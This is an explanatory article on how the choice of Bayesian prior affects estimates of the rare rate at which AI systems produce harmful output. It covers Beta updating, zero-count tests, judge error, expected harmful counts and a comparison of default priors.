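# Prior choice in Bayesian estimates of how often an AI system produces harmful output

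## What a harm rate is and where the prior enters

Before an AI system is released, developers and outside evaluators send it prompts and count how many of its outputs are harmful. They use that count to estimate how often the system will produce harmful output in use. The count is often zero or close to it, while the number of outputs in use is very large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each. That system will produce one harmful output a day on average, but a test of a few thousand outputs will almost always find none.

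A Bayesian estimate of a harm rate begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the rate that represents what the analyst believed before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test counts to produce a second distribution, the posterior. Most reasonable priors lead to much the same posterior if the test turned up hundreds of harmful outputs, but if it turned up one or none, the choice of prior can move the estimate by orders of magnitude and influence the verdict.

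### What the rate is conditional on

The harmful-output rate, θ, is the probability that a judge labels an output harmful when the system produces it under stated prompts and settings. The judge may be a human annotator, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the same kind of quantity for a single prompt, as the probability that a randomly generated output has the property the judge looks for. Changing the prompts, settings or judge can change the rate a great deal, so a rate quoted without them has no definite meaning.

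Wording alone can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues took requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful queries, and had a language model paraphrase each one 25 times without trying to trick the system under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the harm probability of Phi-4, a small open model, at about one in a million. For the worst of the 25 paraphrases, they estimated it at 0.19.

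The population of prompts matters for the same reason. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions, which requires a different calculation. Real use may differ from both. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations provide little evidence about how often undesired behaviour will occur in deployment, because their prompts cover too little, do not represent real use and are generally recognisable as tests. A Bayesian analysis of such a test gives a posterior for the rate on the test prompts, and extending it to real users requires a further argument.

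A measured harm rate also depends on the sampling settings. A language model usually picks each successive piece of text at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most probable piece. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. Its single greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1.0, at least one was harmful for 74.0%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is based on a single attempt per query and the other on 10,000, but they show that testing only the greedy answer can miss many queries for which the model sometimes produces harmful output. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts under five random seeds at each of four temperatures.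 For the same Llama model, the share of prompts whose label changed from seed to seed rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at 1.0. Both studies used small models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the largest systems.

A harm rate also depends on how the outputs are judged. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes automated evaluations as ones in which software, often another language model, grades the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same outputs, 520 from each of two models under the same attack. The judges' harm rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One judge scored outputs from 1 to 5, and its harm rate was 4.6% when scores of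 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

A little algebra shows why judge error hurts most when harm is rare. Let q1 be the probability that the judge flags a harmful output and q0 the probability that it passes a harmless one. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the share of outputs flagged then estimates

θ · q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

and this equals θ only if the judge is perfect. Suppose the system never produces harm and the judge raises a false alarm on 1 harmless output in 1,000. A test of 1,000 outputs will then show about one harmful output, and that one is spurious. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the flagged rate is still about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same upward bias at low true rates. More sampling does not help, since a larger test only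 measures the false-alarm rate more precisely.

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is also optimistic compared with Wan and colleagues' results. Their human annotator judged 48 of the 1,040 responses harmful and the other 992 harmless. Of those 992, the HarmBench classifier flagged 6, Llama Guard 3 flagged 20, a list of refusal phrases flagged 27 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 45. These are false-alarm rates of 0.6% to 4.5%. They are rough figures, because the prompts were adversarial and the reference labels came from one person, but they are still large compared with the harm rates a developer would like to demonstrate.

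Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a way to correct for a judge's errors when certifying that a failure rate lies below a threshold. They estimate the judge's two error rates on a small set of human-labelled outputs, shift the threshold accordingly, and widen the margin to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. Without such a correction, θ reflects the judge's errors as well as the system's behaviour, as Kher and colleagues note for a judge whose labels are random.

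### The binomial model and the Beta update

Suppose the analyst collects n outputs and the judge labels r of them harmful. If every output has the same probability θ of being harmful, and the outputs are independent of one another, the probability of seeing exactly r harmful outputs follows the binomial formula:

Pr(r | θ) = C(n, r) · θ^r · (1 − θ)^(n − r)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the n outputs are harmful. It does not depend on θ, so it drops out of what follows.

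The standard prior for a rate is the Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) · (1 − θ)^(b − 1), with a and b both positive. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior by likelihood, and since both are powers of θ and 1 − θ, the exponents add:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

The analyst adds the number of harmful outputs to *a* and the number of harmless ones to *b*. The prior therefore acts like *a* earlier harmful outputs and *b* earlier harmless ones, though *a* and *b* don't have to be whole numbers. The sum *a* + *b* is the prior weight, the number of observations the prior counts for.

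Analysts usually report a summary of the posterior rather than the whole distribution. The posterior mean, (a + r) / (a + b + n), is the average value of θ under the posterior and also the probability that the next output will be harmful. For an analyst who accepts the prior and the model, θ lies below the 95% upper bound with probability 0.95.

The choice of summary depends on how the number will be used. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Calculating the chance that she had the disorder required an estimate of the test's false-positive rate. Using a cautious 95% upper limit for that rate gave a 1.8% chance, while using the posterior mean,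 from a prior based on medical advice, gave 5.3%. The cautious estimate of the false-positive rate therefore made the disorder look about three times less likely. An upper bound is suitable for checking whether a rate is below some limit, but the mean or the full posterior is a safer input to further calculations.

A predictive probability is the posterior probability of a future event, for example that the next m outputs will contain no harm. For a known θ that probability is (1 − θ)^m. Since θ is unknown, the analyst averages this expression over the posterior, and for a Beta posterior the average has an exact form:

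Pr(no harm in the next m) = B(a + r, b + n − r + m) / B(a + r, b + n − r)

where B is the beta function, available in any statistical package. Putting the posterior mean into (1 − θ)^m gives a different and lower answer. Take a deliberately crude posterior that allows two rates, 0.0001 and 0.0019, with equal probability. The mean is 0.001, and a fixed rate of 0.001 gives a 37% chance that the next 1,000 outputs are all harmless. Averaging over the two possible rates gives 53%, because in half the cases the rate is so low that a clean run is very likely.

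### When the outputs are not independent

The binomial formula assumes that outputs are independent given θ. This holds if the analyst draws each prompt independently at random from the population of interest and takes one output per prompt. The prompts may differ widely in risk, and θ is then the average harm rate across that population.

If an evaluator takes 100 outputs from each of ten prompts, she can't treat them as 1,000 independent observations of a wider population of prompts. If outputs to the same prompt nearly always share a label, she has something closer to ten observations. Repeated greedy decoding of one prompt is the extreme case, although Larsen found a little variation between runs at temperature zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses the same problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text, and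 shows that error bars are wrong when they ignore the grouping. A model with a separate rate for each prompt can represent such groups.

The judge can also introduce dependence. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 responses from one model that their annotator did not count, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Such errors come in batches whose size depends on how many prompts on the topic the test contains. In each of these cases, the formula overstates the information in the test, so the posterior is too narrow.

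### A thousand outputs and no harm

Suppose a judge labels none of 1,000 sampled outputs harmful, so n = 1,000 and r = 0, and assume for now that the outputs are independent. The observed rate is zero, which is close to useless as an estimate of θ. Winkler and colleagues call this a zero-numerator problem and note that a count of zero points to a low probability but does not imply a probability of zero. The usual error bar does not help either, because its width depends on the square root of θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n, where θ̂ is the observed rate, and so is zero when θ̂ is zero. Bowyer and colleagues give this as one reason to abandon the usual formula for small tests.

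A better start is to ask how often a test like this one would come out clean under various true rates.

| True rate θ | Chance of no harm in 1,000 outputs | Expected harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

The second row gives the rule of three. After n independent outputs without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 for θ, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.3%. OpenAI uses the same arithmetic in a study that regenerated responses to about 100,000 real conversations, where a true rate of roughly 0.003% would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

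Every weakness described above also affects the limit. If the 1,000 outputs carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the exact limit would be about 26%. The limit also rises when the judge misses harmful outputs. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as harmful. With a judge of that sensitivity, a limit of 0.3% on the flagged rate becomes about 0.53% on the rate of actual harm.

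The rule of three needs no prior. One reason to use one anyway is that 0.3% is a confidence limit. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, would give a limit at or above the true rate about 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system's rate is below 0.3%, although, as Bowyer and colleagues remark, people commonly read confidence intervals that way. The table gives the chance of a clean test for each assumed rate. Calculating the probability of each rate given a clean test requires Bayes' theorem, which requires a prior, meaning a probability for each rate before the test.

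The 0.3% limit also leaves too wide a range of possible rates. Rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are both well below it, and the chance of a test with no harmful outputs is 90% at the first rate and 99.9% at the second. Such a result hardly helps distinguish the two rates, yet over a million outputs the first would produce about a hundred harmful outputs and the second about one. Any judgment about which rate is more plausible therefore has to depend mostly on the prior.

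If none of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, the posterior is Beta(a, b + 1,000), and its mean is a / (a + b + 1,000). The test adds 1,000 to the denominator, but the numerator is still just the prior's a. If two analysts use the same modest value of b, but one sets a to 0.01 and the other sets it to 1, the first will report a mean harm rate about a hundred times lower from the same outputs.

The person who chooses a and b may work for a developer who wants to release the system or for a critic who wants to stop it. This raises the questions of how far the prior can change the estimated harm rate, and whether anything can keep that person's preferred result from influencing the choice of prior.

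## Checking beforehand whether the prior will matter

The influence of a Beta prior on the posterior mean follows a simple formula, so an analyst can work out before a test how much the prior is likely to matter. For common events, a few dozen outcomes bring the posterior means from very different priors close together. The choice of prior is a much greater concern when harm is rare, and the number to check then is nθ, the expected number of harmful outputs in the test.

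### The posterior mean as a weighted average

Write κ for the prior weight a + b, and m for the prior mean a/κ, so that a = κm. After n outputs, r of them harmful, the posterior mean is

(κm + r) / (κ + n) = κ/(κ + n) · m + n/(κ + n) · r/n

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean m and the observed rate r/n. The prior mean's share of the average is κ/(κ + n), which shrinks as more outputs are tested. With a prior weight κ of 2, the share is 67% after one output, 6% after 31 and 0.2% after 1,000.

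Now suppose two analysts use priors of the same weight κ but with different means, m and m'. They see the same outputs, so the second term is the same for both and cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Their posterior means differ by

κ/(κ + n) · |m − m'|

whatever the test turns up. An optimist who starts from a mean of 0.1 and a pessimist who starts from 0.9, both with a prior weight of 2, disagree by 0.8 before the test and by less than 0.05 after 31 outputs.

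### A replay study on ordinary benchmarks

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this on real evaluation data in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They had entered a competition, described in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), that asks for code to predict how AI models will respond to hidden benchmark items, given a few observed responses. They treated each pairing of a system with a benchmark as having one unknown success rate. They gave that rate a Beta prior of weight 2, with a mean taken from public evaluation results, and updated it on at most 31 outcomes.

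They then replayed the same data under other priors, using eight random splits of each of 79 system-benchmark pairs, for a total of 632 runs. In each split, they updated on the outcomes of half the items and scored the predictions on the other half.

The score was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while a prediction of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

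p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is chance variation that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong.

After 31 outcomes, the prior mean hardly mattered. The mean taken from public results gave an average score of 0.17415 (lower is better), and fixed means between 0.1 and 0.9 gave scores from 0.17416 to 0.17508. Ergun and colleagues had fitted their prior to about 17.7 million public responses, but it scored only about 0.00001 better than a fixed mean of 0.5. The prior weight mattered more. A weight of 32 worsened the score to 0.1919, because the prior mean still made up 51% of the estimate.

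The team had tuned its method on the same 79 pairs, so the scores are exploratory. The formula makes the gap between priors shrink regardless of this tuning.

### Why this does not carry over to rare harm

The average success rate in the public results that Ergun and colleagues used was about 0.51, so a disagreement of 0.05 is small by comparison. A harm rate may be 1 in 1,000 or far lower, and at such rates the same formula gives a much less reassuring result.

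Suppose the optimist and the pessimist, again with prior means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a prior weight of 2, test the same 1,000 outputs. Their posterior means then differ by 2/1,002 × 0.8, or about 0.0016. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, this difference is larger than the rate itself. If the test finds no harm, the optimist estimates a rate of 0.0002 and the pessimist 0.0018, or about 200 and 1,800 harmful outputs per million.

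Those two estimates differ by a factor of nine, exactly as the priors did before the test. This is no accident. For two priors of equal weight, the ratio of the posterior means is

(κm + r) / (κm' + r)

and n does not appear in it. A million clean outputs would lower both estimates but leave them ninefold apart. Only harmful outputs bring them together. The ratio falls to 2.3 after one harmful output, 1.5 after three, 1.16 after ten and 1.02 after a hundred.

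Hardly anyone would start from a harm rate of 0.9, but more plausible priors can also produce very different estimates. Priors with means of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, again with a weight of 2, give estimates that stay a hundredfold apart until a harmful output appears. A single harmful output would bring the estimates within 0.2% of each other, because each prior counts for far less than one earlier harmful output. But if the true rate is low enough, the test probably won't include one.

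The Brier score would not show any of this. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the squared-error penalty for a given relative error depends on the scale of the rate. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000 and the forecast is 1 in 1,000. The penalty for this hundredfold error is (0.00099)², or about one millionth. That is nearly a thousand times smaller than the spread of scores in the replay study, which already looked negligible. A forecast of exactly zero gets an even smaller penalty, one ten-billionth.

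Parulekar and Liu want a score for rare events to penalise a given relative error about equally whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. They also want it to stay finite when the estimate is zero, and to let the user penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Williams and colleagues also care mostly about relative error when they forecast misbehaviour rates, so they divide the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. That ratio is undefined when a count is zero, so they add half an event to every count and one to every total. This gives the posterior mean under a default prior, so their measure of forecast error depends on the choice of prior when no harmful output is observed.

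### What a large expected count guarantees

The ratio formula contains r, which the analyst does not know before the test. The expected value of r is nθ, the number of outputs times the harm rate. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, prove that the posterior mean is accurate for a wide class of priors when nθ is large enough. Their motivating case is a physician choosing between a routine surgery and a new drug, each with a rare but life-threatening complication. She needs to know how many patient records it takes for her Bayesian estimates to reliably show which treatment is safer.

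For a single rate, the theorem guarantees a number N for any tolerance ε, say 0.1. Whenever nθ, the expected number of harmful outputs, is at least N, the posterior mean falls within a fraction ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − ε. N depends on the tolerance and the prior but not on θ, so the same N serves for a rate of 1 in 100 and a rate of 1 in a billion. The best earlier result, by Diaconis and Freedman in 1990, required the expected number of harmful outputs to grow in proportion to 1/θ. A rate ten times lower therefore required a hundred times as many test outputs, compared with ten times as many under the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues.

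The theorem applies to priors whose density is positive and continuous between 0 and 1 and behaves like a power of θ near zero, and like a power of 1 − θ near one. Every Beta prior qualifies. The proof first shows that such a prior can never count for more than a limited number of extra observations. Apart from a small percentage error, the posterior mean always lies between

(r + a) / (n + γ) and (r + γ) / (n + γ)

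where γ is a constant that depends on the prior and on the error allowed. For a Beta prior it is simply the prior weight. Once r is large compared with γ, both limits are close to the observed rate r/n, and once nθ is large, the observed rate is very likely to be close to θ.

*Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, a 2016 preprint by Fudenberg and colleagues, shows that N = 2/ε³ expected harmful outputs are enough for the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). With ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 expected harmful outputs for a 90% chance of coming within 10% of the true rate. This bound is loose, and a normal approximation puts the real requirement nearer 270. The preprint also gives a general formula, N = 8/ε³ + 3γ/ε. For a Beta prior and ε = 0.1, this comes to 8,000 plus 30 times the prior weight, so a weight of 2 adds only 60 to the threshold, but a weight of 1,000 adds 30,000.

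The condition on nθ cannot be weakened. With a uniform prior and a test of 1,000 outputs, the posterior mean is 1/1,002 if no output is harmful and higher otherwise. If the true rate is 1 in 8,000, so that nθ is 0.125, the estimate is at least about eight times too high, whatever the test result. The same happens with a million outputs and a rate of 1 in 8 million. A larger test does not help if the rate is proportionally lower, so any valid condition must keep nθ above some level.

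In that example the error is on the cautious side, but a prior with a small *a* can make the estimate too low. With a Beta(0.01, 1) prior and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 outputs that finds no harmful ones gives an estimate about a hundred times too low.

The theorem also fails for some priors, no matter how high a minimum is set for nθ. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to e^(−1/θ), which vanishes exponentially fast as θ approaches zero. The preprint shows that after n outputs the posterior mean under this prior is at least 1/(8√n), whatever the data. After a million clean outputs it is still at least 1 in 8,000, while the uniform prior would put it at about 1 in a million. The number of outputs needed to overcome this prior grows with the square of 1/θ, so no fixed expected number of harmful outputs, nθ, is enough.

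Few analysts would use that formula. A more plausible choice is a prior that rules out all rates below 1 in 10,000, which has the same defect in a stronger form because no number of clean outputs can bring the estimate below that rate.

Fudenberg and colleagues extend the theorem to comparisons of how harmful two systems are, such as a developer's old and new models. If both priors meet the condition and both systems get a reasonable share of the test, the ranking is likely to be correct as long as the expected count is large for the more harmful system, however low the safer system's rate is. But if the safer system has the exponentially vanishing prior, one system can be at least twice as harmful as the other and still get the lower estimate more often than not, even with an arbitrarily large expected count. An analyst should therefore justify any difference between the two systems' priors.

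### A planning table

Before a test, the analyst can multiply the planned number of outputs by the harm rates that would matter for the decision.

| True harm rate | nθ for 1,000 outputs | nθ for 10,000 outputs | nθ for 100,000 outputs | nθ for 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

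When the expected number of harmful outputs, nθ, is well below 1, the test will probably find none and the prior will largely determine the estimate. With a prior weight of 2, the optimist and the pessimist from the earlier example end up 16% apart after about ten harmful outputs and 2% apart after a hundred. For the prior to matter little, nθ has to be large compared with *a*, the number of earlier harmful outputs that the prior counts for, and the number of outputs has to be large compared with the prior weight. A prior worth 50 earlier harmful outputs will still strongly affect the estimate from a test that finds ten.

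The true rate is unknown before the test, but measurements on similar systems can indicate which row to use. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found that, of every 100,000 responses, about 110 contained disallowed sexual content, 16 assisted violent wrongdoing and 4 contained disallowed self-harm content. A test of 1,000 similar conversations would on average contain 1.1, 0.16 and 0.04 such responses. For at least the last two categories, the estimate from such a test would depend almost entirely on the prior.

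An expected count is also only an average, so a planner who needs a minimum number of harmful outputs should aim for an expected count above that minimum. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in their audit if it appeared at least ten times among some 700,000 responses. To keep the chance of fewer than ten appearances to 0.5%, they had to set the detectable rate at about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected appearances.

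Seeing an event is much easier than measuring its rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) estimates rates as low as 0.001% from about 100,000 responses, which amounts to one observed event. With that little data, the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates would still differ by a factor of 2.3.

If the table shows that nθ will be too small, the analyst can enlarge the test, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000 it would take 10 million outputs to expect a hundred harmful ones. Angell and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer samples for a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harm more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples,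 a number that would yield an expected 0.05 harmful outputs under ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It also produces weighted outputs rather than a plain count, so the simple Beta update no longer applies.

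## Default priors and how far they disagree

A default prior comes from a rule or convention and uses no evidence about the system under test. Statisticians have proposed several defaults for a rate, so the analyst still has to choose one, even though defaults are appealing because they seem to remove that choice. After a test with no harmful outputs, two respectable defaults give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and a careless variant can lower the estimate a hundredfold.

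### Four candidates

In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) names three popular default priors and proposes a fourth. All have the form Beta(a, a), where a is 1 for the uniform prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior, 1/3 for Kerman's neutral prior and 0 for the Haldane prior. The two parameters are equal because a default should give consistent answers whether the analyst counts harmful or harmless outputs. The first three priors therefore have a mean harm rate of 50%, which is implausible for a system close to release. Winkler and colleagues prefer informative priors when no events are observed, partly because defaults leave out what the analyst knows.

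The argument for the uniform prior goes back to Thomas Bayes. Berger, Bernardo and Sun explain in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that he wanted every possible count r, from 0 to n, to be equally likely before the test. The uniform prior achieves this, because averaging the binomial formula over all values of θ gives each count a probability of 1/(n + 1). According to the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Bayes apparently had doubts about the argument, which were part of the reason he did not publish the work in his lifetime.

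The main objection to the uniform prior is that it is flat on only one scale. If the rate θ has a uniform distribution, then θ², the chance that two outputs in a row are harmful, does not. An analyst who claimed equal ignorance about θ² would need a different prior for θ. Each of the older defaults is flat on some scale, so flatness alone cannot determine which prior to use. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) gives the scales: θ itself for the uniform prior, arcsin(2θ − 1) for the Jeffreys prior, and the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), for the Haldane prior.

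The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary outputs to the data, so its posterior mean equals the observed rate. There is also a theoretical argument for it. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, recounts how the physicist E. T. Jaynes looked for priors that stay the same when the units change. For events counted over time, only a prior proportional to 1/rate is unaffected by a switch from minutes to hours. The same kind of argument, applied to a binomial rate, leads to Beta(0, 0).

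The Beta(0, 0) prior is improper, which means it is not a probability distribution because its density integrates to infinity. The posterior is proper once a test has produced at least one harmful and one harmless output. If all n outputs are harmless, the posterior is proportional to θ^(−1) · (1 − θ)^(n − 1), which still integrates to infinity near zero, so it has no mean and no upper credible bound. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, accept an improper prior only if it gives a proper posterior for every possible data set. Beta(0, 0) fails this condition in any test where every output could be harmless.

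Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), puts the posterior median almost exactly at the observed rate r/n, because the median of a Beta(a, b) distribution is approximately (a − 1/3) / (a + b − 2/3). The true rate is then about equally likely to lie above or below the observed rate. In Kerman's example of one event in 40 trials, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 1/40 is 0.508 with his prior, 0.373 with the Haldane prior, 0.570 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.726 with the uniform prior. But he limits this property to counts above zero and below n. With no harmful outputs, the observed rate is zero and the whole posterior lies above it, so the argument for 1/3 no longer applies.

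### Deriving the Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would lead to the same conclusions on every scale. His rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how much an output can be expected to reveal about θ. Let x be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The logarithm of its probability is

x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ)

and the second derivative of this with respect to θ is

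−x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)²

The Fisher information is minus the average of that second derivative. Since x averages θ,

I(θ) = θ/θ² + (1 − θ)/(1 − θ)² = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

A fixed number n of independent outputs carries n times as much information, but n is a constant and drops out. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root:

√I(θ) = θ^(−1/2) · (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

This is the density of Beta(1/2, 1/2), up to a constant factor of 1/π.

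The square root makes the rule independent of scale. If φ is another way of expressing the rate, the Fisher information for φ equals I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)², and its square root is √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|. Converting a probability density from θ to φ multiplies it by the same factor, |dθ/dφ|. Two analysts who apply the rule on different scales therefore get the same prior.

### In what sense it is the reference prior

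Reference prior theory also gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), but by a different argument. It defines the expected information from a test as the average divergence of the posterior from the prior. The more information about θ a prior already contains, the less the data can add, so the prior that maximises the expected information seems a natural default. For a test of fixed size, though, Berger and colleagues point out that this prior typically puts all its probability on a discrete set of values, which change with the sample size. They therefore consider k repetitions of the test, let k grow without limit, and choose the prior that maximises the information in that limit.

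A short calculation shows why the result is the Jeffreys prior. After a large number k of outputs, the posterior is close to a normal curve around the true θ, with variance θ(1 − θ)/k, almost regardless of the prior. The formula in Berger and colleagues' 2009 paper takes the average logarithm of the posterior density at the true θ and exponentiates it. For the normal curve, this gives a constant times √(k/(θ(1 − θ))). k cancels when the density is scaled, which leaves θ^(−1/2) · (1 − θ)^(−1/2).

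The word "reference" thus refers to behaviour with unlimited data. The data may not dominate the prior after 1,000 clean outputs, when the expected number of harmful outputs may be far below one. Berger and colleagues see default priors as conventions that the profession can agree on because the resulting procedures perform well, and they do not claim that their own prior is objective in any absolute sense.

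### The defaults after 1,000 outputs

The table applies the four priors to a test of 1,000 independent outputs, of which zero, one or three are harmful. It also includes Beta(0.01, 0.01), a proper prior that some analysts might use in place of Beta(0, 0).

| Prior | Mean, 0 harmful | 95% bound, 0 harmful | Mean, 1 harmful | 95% bound, 1 harmful | Mean, 3 harmful | 95% bound, 3 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
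| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 0.299% | 0.200% | 0.473% | 0.399% | 0.773% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.050% | 0.192% | 0.150% | 0.390% | 0.350% | 0.702% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.033% | 0.147% | 0.133% | 0.361% | 0.333% | 0.678% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.001% | 0.0003% | 0.101% | 0.301% | 0.301% | 0.630% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | 0.100% | 0.299% | 0.300% | 0.629% |

After a clean test, the uniform mean is twice the Jeffreys mean and three times the neutral mean. The upper bounds are closer together, but an evaluator who requires a bound below 0.2% would still pass the system under the Jeffreys prior and fail it under the uniform prior. She would need about 560 more clean outputs to bring the uniform bound down to the Jeffreys value.

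Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives a very different result from the other priors in the table. After 1,000 harmless outputs and no harmful ones, its 95% upper bound is 3.4 in a million. The uniform prior would need about 890,000 harmless outputs to reach the same bound. Nearly all of this apparent safety comes from the prior. Before the test, Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives a 44% probability to rates below one in a million and another 44% to rates within one in a million of 100%. A few harmless outputs rule out the rates near 100%, and after 1,000 the probability of a rate below one in a million is 94%. This posterior is so skewed that its mean, 10 in a million, is above its 95% upper bound.

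Making the two parameters even smaller makes the problem worse. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), the upper bound after the same clean test is about 3 in 10^26. Berger and colleagues warn about this practice when estimating a variance. They say that a vague proper prior that approximates a bad improper one has the same defects and can hide them, because the software now returns an answer. Here, the improper Haldane prior at least fails visibly, since it gives no proper posterior after a clean test.

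Observing a single harmful output removes most of the disagreement between the priors. The largest and smallest means in the table then differ by a factor of 2.0, and the bounds by a factor of 1.6. With three harmful outputs, the factors are 1.3 and 1.2. Berger and colleagues give an example with 5 events in 30 trials, where the means are 0.188 under the uniform prior and 0.177 under the Jeffreys prior, and they call the difference negligible.

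### The sampling plan changes the Jeffreys prior

The derivation above assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of outputs in advance. Some evaluators instead keep testing until the system first produces harmful output. Sun and Berger (2008) show in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* that the Jeffreys rule then gives a different prior.

When the number of outputs N depends on the results, the total Fisher information is the average of N multiplied by the information in one output. If the tester stops at the first harmful output, N averages 1/θ, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 outputs on average to produce one. The total information is therefore

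(1/θ) · 1/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1/(θ²(1 − θ))

and its square root gives a prior proportional to θ^(−1) · (1 − θ)^(−1/2). In the notation of the Beta distribution this is Beta(0, 1/2), an improper prior with more weight near zero than the usual Jeffreys prior. The impropriety does no damage under this plan, since the test can only end with a harmful output in the data.

Suppose two testers see the same 999 harmless outputs followed by the same harmful one. One had planned to test exactly 1,000 outputs, so her Jeffreys posterior is Beta(1.5, 999.5), with a mean of 0.150% and an upper bound of 0.390%. The other had planned to stop at the first harmful output, so his Jeffreys posterior is Beta(1, 999.5), with a mean of 0.100% and an upper bound of 0.299%.

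The stopping rule affects the estimate even when a test finds no harmful outputs. A tester with a limited budget might stop at the first harmful output or after 1,000 outputs, whichever comes first. The average number of outputs tested, N, is then (1 − (1 − θ)^1000)/θ, where θ is the rate of harmful output. If all 1,000 outputs are harmless, the Jeffreys prior for this rule gives a mean of about 0.042% and an upper bound of about 0.16%, compared with 0.050% and 0.19% for a test fixed at 1,000 outputs.

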